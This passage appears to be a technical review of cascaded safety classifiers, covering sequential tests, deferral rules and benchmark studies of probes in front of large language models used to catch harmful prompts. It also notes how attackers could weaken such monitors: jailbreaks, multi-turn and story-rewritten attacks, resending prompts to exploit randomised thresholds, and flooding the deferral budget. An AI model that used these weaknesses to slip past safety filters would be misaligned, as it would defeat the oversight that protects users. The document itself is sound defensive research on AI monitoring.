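A filter can use Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* from the 1940s, which WaldBoost adapted for face detection. After each check, the filter computes the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which is the probability of the evidence so far if the input is harmful, divided by its probability if the input is harmless. The filter blocks the input if $\Lambda$ reaches an upper boundary $A$, allows it if $\Lambda$ falls to a lower boundary $B$, and otherwise runs another check.

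The boundaries limit the error rates for the same reason that WaldBoost's rule limits the share of faces lost. The share of harmful inputs that the test blocks is at least $A$ times the share of harmless ones, and the share of harmful inputs that it allows is at most $B$ times the share of harmless ones. The miss rate $M$ and false-alarm rate $F$ therefore satisfy

$$F \le \frac{1-M}{A}, \qquad M \le B\,(1-F).$$

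Target rates of 2% for misses and 0.2% for false alarms give $A = 0.98/0.002 = 490$ and $B = 0.02/0.998 \approx 0.02$. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, independently of the other checks. A flag then multiplies $\Lambda$ by 90, and a pass multiplies it by about 0.101. Two flags give 8,100, so the test blocks the input. Two passes give 0.0102, so the test allows it. One of each gives about 9, so the test continues.

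Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer checks on average than Wald's sequential test, for either kind of input. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of independent checks that have the same error rates and use the same amount of compute. A cascade has a few layers that use different amounts of compute and make correlated errors, so the best boundaries differ from layer to layer.

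C. K. Chow studied a single classifier that can abstain from answering, first for character recognition in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and $d$ for abstaining, and the classifier's best answer is right with probability $\eta$. The expected penalty for answering is $1-\eta$, so the classifier should abstain when $\eta < 1-d$. With $d = 0.05$, it should abstain whenever its best answer is less than 95% likely to be right.

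### The best rule for two classifiers

Chow's rule is also the best deferral rule if the second classifier is always right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the rule for a second classifier that makes mistakes. They took two trained classifiers as given and looked for the choice of deferrals that minimises errors when the escalation rate can be at most $\tau$:

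$$\min\; \Pr(\text{first wrong, not deferred}) + \Pr(\text{second wrong, deferred}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{deferred}) \le \tau.$$

Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second classifiers are right about input $x$. Deferring $x$ lowers the expected number of errors by $\eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x)$, which we can call the gain. The best use of a limited number of deferrals is to start with the largest gain and work down until the limit is reached or no positive gains remain. If $c$ is the gain at the cutoff, charging a price of $c$ per deferral without any limit leads to the same choices. (This equivalence needs mild assumptions about the distribution. If many inputs have a gain of exactly $c$, for instance, the price alone doesn't determine how many of them to defer.)

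With a price, the operator can consider each input separately. Keeping it has an expected loss of $1-\eta_1(x)$, and deferring it has an expected loss of $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. The best rule is therefore to defer when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c.$$

Suppose $c = 0.05$. On one input, the first classifier is right with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.95. The gain is 0.35, and deferring lowers the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.10. On another input, both classifiers are right with probability 0.55, so the gain is zero and deferring raises the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.50. The first classifier's confidence is slightly lower on the second input, so any confidence threshold that defers the first input also defers the second.

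Deferring the least confident inputs can waste the entire budget. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are like the first input, 100 are like the second, and both classifiers are right 99% of the time on the other 800. If the operator can defer 100 inputs, this rule selects the second group and leaves the expected number of errors at 93. Deferring the first group instead reduces it to 58.

The cutoff also measures how much a higher limit on escalation would reduce errors. At a cutoff of 0.05, raising the escalation rate by one percentage point would lower the error rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

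### When confidence is enough

An operator can't apply the best rule directly, because running the second classifier on every input to estimate $\eta_2(x)$ would use the computation the cascade is meant to save. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that deferring by the first classifier's confidence gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if $\eta_1$ and $\eta_1-\eta_2$ rank inputs in the same order. This holds, for example, if the second classifier is equally reliable on every input. The proof uses the true probability that the first classifier is right, so it applies to the classifier's reported confidence only if that confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the true probability.

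Deferring when the first classifier has low confidence can fail if the second classifier is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model could recognise all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second had trained on all the dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the others. Deferring by the first model's confidence sent the second many photographs without dogs, which it classified badly. A rule that compared both models' confidence was considerably more accurate, but had little advantage when the second model had trained on all the photographs. A safety filter would have the same problem if its second classifier were a language model that classified English messages well and messages in other languages badly.

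Noisy labels also cause problems for deferring by confidence. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another dataset. Neither model could learn those classes, but deferring by confidence kept sending their images to the larger model. A safety filter could likewise waste deferrals on messages that human reviewers label inconsistently. Deferring by confidence also did worse when some classes were rare in training and common in testing, because the larger model handled the rare classes better.

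A possible remedy is to train a small extra network to predict the gain from deferring, using the first classifier's output. For each validation example, the network's target is 1 if only the second classifier was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. Deferring based on this prediction worked better than deferring based on confidence in all three settings. But when the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs, the specialist's advantage was harder to predict, and the extra network overfitted its training data despite having only two small hidden layers. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, a method for safety monitoring, also predicts the benefit of deferring.

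### When a miss costs more than a wrong block

So far every error has cost the same. Let $L_m$ again be the loss from a miss and $L_f$ the loss from a wrong block, and let $h$ be the probability that an input is harmful, given the first classifier's score. Suppose the second classifier has miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ on the inputs it receives, whatever their first score. The three options have these expected losses:

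$$\text{allow: } hL_m, \qquad \text{block: } (1-h)L_f, \qquad \text{defer: } c + h\,m\,L_m + (1-h)\,f\,L_f.$$

Comparing deferral with each of the others gives two thresholds:

$$h_{\text{low}} = \frac{c + fL_f}{(1-m)L_m + fL_f}, \qquad h_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-f)L_f - c}{(1-f)L_f + mL_m}.$$

The first classifier should allow an input below $h_{\text{low}}$, block it above $h_{\text{high}}$, and defer it in between. The cascade for Gemini mentioned earlier has two such thresholds. The first layer of a clearing cascade uses only the lower threshold, and the first layer of a blocking cascade uses only the upper one. Raising $c$ moves the thresholds towards each other until they meet. At higher values of $c$, deferral is never worthwhile.

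With $c = 0.05$, $m = 10\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a miss | Loss from a wrong block | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67% | 47% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 15% | 98.5% |

Both thresholds fall as misses become more harmful. The lower one falls because allowing an input becomes riskier. The upper one falls because the second classifier might allow a harmful input that the first could have blocked. If the second classifier never missed anything, the upper threshold would not change.

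When a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block, deferring the least certain inputs is the wrong policy, even if the second classifier is equally reliable on all inputs. An input with a 60% chance of being harmful should be blocked at once, although the first classifier is very unsure about it, while an input with a 2% chance should go to the second classifier, although the first is 98% sure that it is harmless.

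The thresholds apply to the probability of harm in live traffic. A classifier calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might give a message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, those odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. An operator who skipped this correction would block the message in the second row of the table instead of deferring it.

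### Deferring when small models disagree

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between models as the signal for deferral. Several small models vote on an input, and the cascade accepts the majority answer if a large enough share of them agree. Otherwise a larger model decides. The method needs no extra training and works with models that return only an answer, without probabilities.

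Its accuracy guarantee depends on how often the small models agree on a wrong answer. Call the deferral rule safe if, over all inputs, the chance that the cascade accepts the small models' answer *and* that answer is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$. On deferred inputs the cascade makes the same errors as the large model, and on the rest it makes at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{error rate of cascade} \le \text{error rate of large model} + \varepsilon.$$

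If each of $k$ small models costs a fraction $\gamma$ of the large one, the expected cost as a share of running the large model on everything is

$$k^{1-\rho}\,\gamma + \Pr(\text{deferred}).$$

$\rho$ runs from 0, when the small models run one after another, to 1, when $k$ of them running in parallel take no longer than one. (The paper's proposition prints $k^{\rho}$, which contradicts its definition of $\rho$.) Running the models in parallel can remove the extra delay, but total computation still grows with $k$. If three small models each use a fiftieth of the large model's computation and 30% of inputs are deferred, the cascade needs 36% of the computation of running the large model on every input. If each small model uses as much computation as the large one and every input is deferred, the cascade needs $k+1$ times as much.

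The measured savings are less certain than the formula. On ImageNet, Kolawole and colleagues report that a three-layer cascade averages 3.07 billion operations per image, compared with 4.30 billion for the best single model. Their average matches a calculation that counts only the layer where each image stops. Including the earlier layers, as the formula does, gives about 4.84 billion, more than the single model uses. On a sentiment task where the first layer settled 93% of inputs, the same correction still leaves a saving of about 60%.

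The guarantee on overall error is far too weak for safety filters. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, small models that unanimously classify every message as harmless are wrong on only 0.1% of traffic, so they satisfy the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ while letting every harmful message through. A useful guarantee would limit errors on harmful messages alone, for example by requiring that the small models unanimously allow at most 1% of them.

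Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are correct when they tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of easy and hard messages, three filters would all miss the same 5.5% of harmful messages.

The paper sets the voting threshold with about 100 labelled examples and finds that the estimate changes little with more. A stable estimate can still be too imprecise to support a small $\varepsilon$. Even if the threshold accepts no wrong answers in 100 examples, the true rate of accepted wrong answers could be about 3%.

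### Three or more layers

With three layers, the first layer's choice depends on what the later ones will do. Suppose the classifiers are right about an input with probability 0.60, 0.62 and 0.95, and each deferral carries a penalty of 0.05. The first layer should defer, because deferring twice raises the probability of being right by 0.35 for a total penalty of 0.10. Comparing only the first two layers would wrongly favor stopping, because the gain of 0.02 is smaller than the penalty of 0.05.

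The general solution works backwards from the last layer. Let $\ell_t$ be the expected loss from stopping at layer $t$, given the evidence so far, and $\kappa_{t+1}$ the price of running the next layer. The lowest achievable loss from layer $t$ onwards is

$$V_t = \min\big(\ell_t,\; \kappa_{t+1} + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]\big), \qquad V_T = \ell_T.$$

Calculating this exactly requires probabilities that operators rarely know, so practical methods search for good thresholds on sample data. Streeter (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models*, builds the cascade one layer at a time from a pool of trained models. Each model classifies an example only when its estimated accuracy is high enough. At each step, the algorithm considers only models that are accurate enough on the remaining examples they classify, and adds the one that classifies the most per unit of computation.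 This is the greedy rule for ordering filters with an accuracy requirement added. It has the same guarantee that the resulting cascade uses at most four times as much computation as the best cascade made from models that meet the requirement at every step.

Streeter measures accuracy relative to a reference model on the same examples. A fixed requirement such as 80% might be impossible to meet near the end of building the cascade, because the only examples left may be ones that every model gets wrong. On ImageNet, the method needed as little as half the multiplications of the original models at similar accuracy. The guarantees on computation and accuracy apply to the validation examples used to build the cascade.

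#### Choosing thresholds together

*CascadeFilter* keeps the layers fixed and searches for the best pair of thresholds. A small model first reads extracts from a document, then reads the whole document if its first score is too low. A large model decides the remaining cases. The method treats the large model's answers as correct by definition.

A stricter threshold at the first layer can increase the number of errors. Suppose the small model classifies document A correctly and document B incorrectly from extracts, but does the reverse from the full text. Its first scores are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and the cascade accepts its second answer for either document. With a first threshold of 0.2, both documents stop at the first layer and only B is misclassified. Raising the threshold to 0.5 sends only A on, and both are misclassified. Raising it to 0.8 sends both on, and only A is misclassified.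 Raising the second threshold can never add errors, because it only sends more documents to the large model.

The search relies on this difference. For each of up to 32 first thresholds, the algorithm tests second thresholds from strictest to most lenient on a random sample labelled by the large model, and stops at the first one that fails. Because it stops there, it can approve pairs with too many errors only if it wrongly approves the strictest of them. It therefore has to guard against only one false approval per first threshold, however many second thresholds it tests. It then picks the approved pair that requires the least processing, or uses the large model for everything if no pair passes.

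With the default settings, the cascade should agree with the large model on at least 90% of documents in at least 95% of calibration runs. In the experiments, 9 of 260 runs missed the 90% target. Six of these were among the 20 runs for a single task, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times if the true failure rate were 5%. According to the paper, the experiments do not yet confirm the guarantee. The paper also reports that tuning the thresholds separately cost 2.65 times as much as tuning them together, but notes that its cost accounts still need checking.

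The guarantee covers overall agreement but not the miss rate, which is a serious gap when harmful messages are rare. The largest calibration sample had 3,618 labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain about four harmful messages.

#### Training classifiers and routers together

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train the classifiers together with a *router*, which decides when to defer. They aim to minimise the error rate plus the accumulated processing penalty of every layer used. Counting errors gives a loss that changes in jumps, so standard training methods need a continuous substitute. During training, layer $t$ defers with probability $d_t$, so an input stops there with probability $d_1 d_2 \cdots d_{t-1}(1-d_t)$. The substitute loss multiplies each layer's loss and accumulated penalty by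 this probability and adds up the results.

For $T$ layers and $K$ possible labels, they prove that

$$\text{excess true loss} \le 2^{T-1}(K-1) \times \text{excess substitute loss},$$

where "excess" means the distance from the lowest achievable value. With two labels, the factor is 4 for three layers and 512 for ten. It can't be improved in general, because in the worst cases every deferral is close to a coin toss. If every deferral probability in a three-layer cascade is below 10% or above 90%, the factor falls to about 1.2.

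The theorem assumes that each layer's input includes all the relevant information available to earlier layers. This is reasonable if a word list comes before a classifier that processes the whole message, but it may fail if the first layer is a probe on a model's internal activations and the second receives only text. The bound also doesn't guarantee that training will bring the substitute loss close to its minimum. Liu and colleagues found that routers needed much more labelled data than classifiers in a synthetic test, and they note that joint training can require a lot of computation. Their loss weights all errors equally, so a safety filter would need a version with separate losses for misses and wrong blocks.

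### When traffic changes

All of these methods require future traffic to resemble the calibration data. *CascadeFilter* provides the narrowest guarantee, which covers only the document collection it sampled. It handles a continuing stream by drawing and labelling a new sample for each period. For a chat service, this would certify thresholds for messages already received, but an attacker can change later messages.

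A change in the mix of attacks can invalidate a measured miss rate. In the example of easy and hard messages, a filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 42% if attackers learn to make half of the harmful messages hard, even though the filter and its threshold stay the same.

Attacks can also use up the deferral budget. During an attack, the second classifier would offer a large gain on more inputs, so keeping the same limit on the escalation rate raises the cutoff $c$. The first classifier then makes the final decision on some messages that it would have passed on before the attack. To keep sending those messages to the second classifier, the service has to allow a higher escalation rate during the attack, which takes more compute.

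## Benchmark experiments with two-stage safety classifiers

Researchers have tested several safety cascades on fixed sets of labelled prompts. Most have two layers, with a probe or small model in front of a large language model. The reported reductions in processing are large, but each team measured processing differently and used its own rule for escalating inputs.

### A probe or a retrained block in front of a large classifier

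Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety classifier to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the processing cost. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the cost of classifiers by reusing computation that the protected model already does. Their study, also from Anthropic, came before the deployed system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

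The task was to recognise prompts written to get information about biological weapons. Claude models generated about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and disguised some with ciphers, translations and jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that people had used successfully against another model.

The simplest classifier was a linear probe. If a probe averages activations over a whole prompt, a short dangerous passage in a long text hardly affects the result. A better version gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score $s_t$ and keeps an exponential moving average (EMA):

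$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}.$$

The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. If three consecutive tokens score 1 and the other 997 score 0, the EMA peaks at 0.875, while the plain average is 0.003. A single stray token would raise the EMA only to 0.5.

The other main candidate reused the protected model up to its final block and retrained only that block to classify prompts. On its own, it performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the protected model. The EMA probe performed better than a separate classifier using 2% as much compute but worse than one using 9%, and the probe that used plain averages did worse than one using 0.6%.

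Cunningham and colleagues then built clearing cascades whose second layer was a classifier as large as the protected model. They calculated the expected amount of processing from harmless prompts alone, because harmful ones are too rare in real traffic to affect it much. Using either the EMA probe or the retrained block as the first layer reduced processing more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection.

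The compute figures behind this result are illustrative, because the model's architecture is confidential. The study assumes that the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model and the retrained block uses 4.25%. At these values, a tenfold saving requires the probe to clear at least 90.1% of harmless prompts, or the block to clear at least 94.25%. If the whole cascade is limited to 5%, the block leaves 0.75% for the large classifier and the probe leaves 4.9%. This helps explain why the probe was the better first layer below 5%. If the block actually used 2%, it would leave 3%, and the result could change.

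At some thresholds the cascade slightly outperformed the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two classifiers made different errors, so the first layer removed more of the second layer's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that the advantage may disappear if attackers find prompts that reliably fail to trigger the first layer. At high thresholds the cascade could do worse than its first layer alone, because it treated every prompt that did not reach the second layer as harmless.

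The retrained block had a much higher loss on prompts like those used for training than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. A team that chose its first layer by that loss would probably have rejected the block.

### Escalating the middle of the ranking

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise queries that could lead to unsafe interactions. They trained it on 8,000 synthetic queries written by GPT-4o and tested it on datasets that included online chats, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations and interactions with software tools, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes McKenzie and colleagues' method and uses it as a baseline.

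The cascade ranks a batch of inputs by the probe's score and sends a fixed share from the middle of the ranking to a larger language model. It then averages the two models' scores to get the final score for those inputs. Ranking has an advantage over a fixed threshold because the probe's scores are poorly calibrated. If the probe scored every input above 0.9, a rule that sent on inputs with scores near 0.5 would send none, but ranking would still send the same share.

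The middle of the ranking lies near the border between the two classes when a batch is balanced, but among ordinary harmless messages when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 88% of batches of 128 messages contain no harmful message. If a batch does contain one and the probe gives it a somewhat raised score, that score is probably near the top of the batch, so the rule does not send the message to the larger model. The larger model would then process almost only harmless messages. A chat service would have to centre the escalated range on its decision threshold instead.

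### Two thresholds in front of Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first layer was a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which computed a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and took the highest average. The second layer was usually Flash itself, prompted to classify the request.

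The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The test prompts were deliberately different and included conversations that became malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and prompts of up to about a million tokens.

Two thresholds on the probe's score determined whether the cascade cleared a prompt, flagged it or sent it to the language model.

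To compare classifiers, the researchers combined nine error rates into one weighted average. Each miss rate had a weight of 5. False-alarm rates had a weight of 2 on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks and 50 on ordinary harmless prompts. The weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. For one set of attacks and one set of ordinary prompts, weights of 5 and 50 match the expected-loss formula if

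$$\frac{b\,L_m}{(1-b)\,L_f} = \frac{5}{50}.$$

At a base rate $b$ of 0.1%, this makes one miss about 100 times as bad as one wrong block, even though the weight on misses is a tenth of the weight on wrong blocks.

A low weighted error can therefore go with a high miss rate, as some of the results show:

| Error | Flash alone | Selected probe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
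| Harmless short cybersecurity questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted test error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

(Applying the stated weights to all nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe, so the printed totals seem to use a different average. Flash comes out ahead either way.)

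The probe did better on known jailbreaks and difficult harmless questions, and Flash did better on multi-turn attacks and stories. A cascade can benefit from this difference if the probe gives extreme scores to prompts it classifies well.

#### How the thresholds were found

The search for thresholds starts with a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. It then lets the probe take over prompts from the two ends of its ranking. Let $\ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}$ be the loss on prompt $i$ when the language model decides, and $\ell_{-}^{(i)}$ the loss when the probe clears it. If the probe clears the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts, the total loss changes by

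$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_{-}^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\right).$$

A similar sum, $R(k)$, gives the change when the probe flags the $k$ highest-scoring prompts. Decisions at one end of the ranking don't affect the other, so the algorithm can repeatedly choose the end that adds less loss per call saved.

Suppose that letting the probe flag the top 1,000 prompts lowers the loss by 2 units, because the probe is more accurate there than the language model. Letting it clear the bottom 1,000 adds 1 unit, and every further group adds 3. The algorithm first assigns the top group to the probe, which gives the lowest loss, and then the bottom group, which saves 1,000 more calls to the language model. Sending the top group back to the language model would require more calls and raise the loss.

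A service can fill the gaps between available threshold pairs by choosing at random between two of them for each prompt. The researchers point out that attackers could exploit this by resending a prompt until they get a favourable draw. The setting with the lowest error never needs randomisation.

#### The result and its uncertainty

The best cascade deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. For each language model tested, deferring more prompts than the optimum raised the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than Flash but was a worse second layer at every cost. Used alone, Pro missed 16% of short attacks.

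The figures for cost and deferral don't quite match. Deferring 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3% for the same setting, which would cost about a thirty-third as much, and a cost of one-fiftieth would correspond to deferring 2%. Perhaps the deferred prompts were shorter than average. All of these figures are consistent with a saving of at least tenfold.

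The advantage in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers advise caution in ranking the methods. A few prompts can greatly affect the results under these weights. Flash flagged six of the 812 long harmless prompts, and the selected probe flagged ten.

The intervals for the cascade also use a rough approximation, which treats the cascade's error rate as the average of its two stages' error rates, weighted by how many prompts each handles. With 8% of prompts deferred, this gives 2.59%, the error rate expected if the cascade deferred prompts at random. The cascade can get below Flash's 2.04% only if it selects well which prompts to defer.

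The thresholds come from validation data according to the description of the method, but from a sweep plotted on test data according to the description of the results. The researchers consider the sweep acceptable because it covered only one parameter. Still, picking the lowest point on a test curve makes that point look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

### Predicting what the second classifier would add

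The Gemini thresholds depend only on the probe's score, whereas the best deferral rule uses the difference between the two classifiers' chances of being right. Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict that difference. They call the larger classifier the expert and define the *delegation value* of an input $x$ with true label $y$ as

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x).$$

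If the first probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and the expert gives it 0.9, the value is 0.6. The correct label is unknown when a message arrives, so the second probe estimates the value from the protected model's activations.

One test input was a report on a wrist scan. The safety probe gave it a score of 0.051 and correctly classified it as low-stakes, while the expert classified it as high-stakes with near certainty. Escalating the middle of the ranking would have sent it to the expert and made the result worse. Another input was a question about how to damage someone's car. The safety probe wrongly classified it as low-stakes, and its score was too far from the middle for it to be escalated, although the expert would have classified it correctly. The delegation-value probe correctly escalated the second input and not the first.

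#### Calibrating for a budget

The method also chooses a threshold on the predicted value so that the escalation rate stays within a budget. It does this with labelled data in three steps:

1. On one part of the data, discard any threshold that another one beats on both escalation rate and detection.
2. On a separate part, test the remaining thresholds in order, starting with the one that escalates least. Each test checks whether the data rule out a true escalation rate above the budget. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
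3. Among the thresholds that passed, pick the one with the best detection on the first part.

With the settings used, the true escalation rate stays within the budget in at least 90% of calibrations. This requires a safety margin: with about 555 inputs in the second part, a threshold could pass for a 35% budget only if it escalated at most about 32% of them. In 500 random splits with a 30% budget, the full method went over budget in 3% to 4% of splits.

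#### Strong and weak experts

Pona and colleagues used four of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets. Both probes read the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the strong expert was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a 35% budget, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the middle of the ranking. Its AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes input scores higher than a random low-stakes one, was also 4.0 points higher.

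Ranking each batch by predicted value, without the calibrated threshold, gave nearly the same gains, 2.8 and 3.8 points. The improvement therefore came mostly from the better signal, even though its rank correlation with the true delegation value was only 0.33.

The weak expert was the one-billion-parameter Llama model, prompted to judge the inputs itself. It was usually worse than the probe on its activations. The calibrated method beat the middle-of-the-ranking rule by a larger margin here, with gains of 6.6 points in accuracy and 4.4 in AUROC for the same budget. With a budget of 80%, it escalated only about 35% of inputs, while a fixed quota would escalate the full 80%. It stopped there because more calls to the expert didn't improve the results.

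If the expert's verdict replaces the probe's, a fixed quota reduces accuracy more and more as the budget grows. At 100%, the cascade is as accurate as the weak expert alone. Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues do, limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't reduce the number of expert calls.

The method can also guarantee a target accuracy while minimising escalations. With the strong expert and a target of 80%, picking a threshold that met the target on the calibration data fell short on new data in 43.6% of trials, compared with 5.6% for the calibrated method. However, the calibrated method escalated 45% of inputs on average instead of 21%, and in a third of trials it could not certify any threshold.

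### Widening the escalation margin

Majhi and colleagues used a first layer that needs no graphics processor. Their pipeline checks a prompt against a list of text patterns, then runs LightGBM (a set of decision trees that mainly uses word and character frequencies). If LightGBM's score is within a margin $\delta$ of its decision boundary, the pipeline passes the prompt to a neural network with 130 million parameters.

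The prompts came from nine public jailbreak collections. In one test, the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Another test used copies of the same prompts, obfuscated with swapped letters and invisible characters. In the hardest test, which used five collections that were absent from training, the pipeline missed about 60% of attacks.

The researchers measured the effect of widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15. Their main metric was the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

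| Test prompts | F1 at $\delta = 0.05$ | F1 at $\delta = 0.15$ | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 0.911 | 0.912 | 32.3 → 33.1 ms |
| Obfuscated | 0.943 | 0.941 | 38.3 → 40.4 ms |
| New collections | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39.4 → 42.9 ms |

The wider margin made almost no difference on familiar prompts. On the new collections, it reduced the miss rate from roughly 69% to 60%, judging by the F1 scores. Most of the remaining misses were confident mistakes that fell outside even the wider margin.

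A margin also has to suit the threshold it surrounds. The best LightGBM threshold for detecting toxic comments was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 put the lower limit at zero, so LightGBM could not clear any comments and escalated 99.5% of them.

The pipeline reduced costs, but its other results were less favourable. On familiar prompts, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the pattern list in front of it lowered this to 0.909, with roughly three times as many errors, probably because the list blocks harmless prompts. The pipeline was also slower than the neural network alone, which took 24.3 milliseconds per prompt.

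On the new collections, the researchers estimated that the two-stage classifier costs \$3.58 per million prompts, against \$6.80 for running the neural network on everything. Their figure matches a calculation that counts only the neural network's cost for escalated prompts. But those prompts have already been through LightGBM, which costs \$2.77 per million. Including that cost brings the total to about \$4.15, so the saving is about 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

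### Calibrating guard models

Confident mistakes like these are a problem for any cascade that escalates by confidence. Researchers measure them with *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident on a group of inputs but right on only 70% of them has a gap of 20 percentage points.

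*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) reports calibration errors from 6% to 28% on ten benchmarks for 18 guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similar averages for seven guard models from three of the same families, from 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8% for a version of Granite Guardian. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a calibration error of 13.1% for word-frequency filters, and an accuracy of only 53.3% on a Chinese benchmark unlike their training data.

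The ICML study corrected the models' confidence scores after training, using standard methods that fit a curve from confidence to observed accuracy. This brought the calibration error below 2.5% in most cases. In the resulting cascade, a guard model with two billion parameters classified the inputs for which its confidence score was high and passed the rest to one with eight billion. The cascade's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger model's, and it used 55% less processing than the larger model alone. If processing is proportional to the number of parameters, the small model needs 25% as much per input as the large one, so a total of 45% would mean passing on about 20% of inputs.

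Calibration doesn't necessarily improve the choice of inputs to defer. Temperature scaling, one of the methods tested, divides every score's log-odds by the same number. The least confident 20% of inputs stay the same, so a cascade with a fixed escalation rate would make the same decisions as before. Temperature scaling does help the operator set a threshold based on how bad errors are relative to deferrals. The other two methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, can also move the point at which the model gives both classes equal probability, and so change which inputs are deferred.

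### The studies compared

| Study | Test data | Layers | Rule for escalating | Cost measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Bioweapon prompts, harmless prompts with many edge cases | EMA probe or retrained block, then full-size classifier | Score above one threshold | Illustrative computation, harmless prompts only | Over 10 times cheaper, little loss in detection |
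| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes and low-stakes queries, balanced | Probe, then larger language model | Fixed share from the middle of each batch | Share escalated | Baseline for the study by Pona and colleagues |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Cyberattack prompts, ordinary and difficult harmless prompts | Probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score between two thresholds | Estimated inference cost | Lower error than Flash at about 1/50 of the cost; intervals overlap |
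| Pona and colleagues | Four of McKenzie and colleagues' sets, balanced | Probe, then strong or weak expert | Predicted benefit above a calibrated threshold | Share escalated | At a 35% budget, 2.8 points more accurate than the baseline with the strong expert, 6.6 with the weak one |
| Majhi and colleagues | Jailbreaks, 55% or 97% of test prompts | Patterns, LightGBM, then small neural network | Score within a margin of the boundary | Cloud prices and delay | Wider margin raises F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 on new collections |
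| *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* | Ten harm-detection benchmarks | Guard models of 2 and 8 billion parameters | Low calibrated confidence | Inference cost | 55% cheaper, accuracy within one point |

The reduction in compute ranges from about twofold to fiftyfold, largely because the first layers differ widely in how much compute they use. A probe uses almost none, so a cascade that escalates 5% of traffic can use little more than a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second layer on everything. A cascade whose first layer uses a quarter as much compute as its second can save at most 75%.

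### Escalation rates when harm is rare

An escalation rate measured on a benchmark depends on the share of harmful inputs in it. A layer that escalates 60% of harmful inputs and 10% of harmless ones has a rate of 35% on a balanced test set, but about 10% on traffic where 0.1% of inputs are harmful. A layer that escalates 10% of harmful inputs and 60% of harmless ones also has a rate of 35% on the balanced set, but about 60% on the same traffic. Escalation rates on the balanced set therefore don't show that one layer makes about six times as many calls to the second classifier as the other on this traffic.

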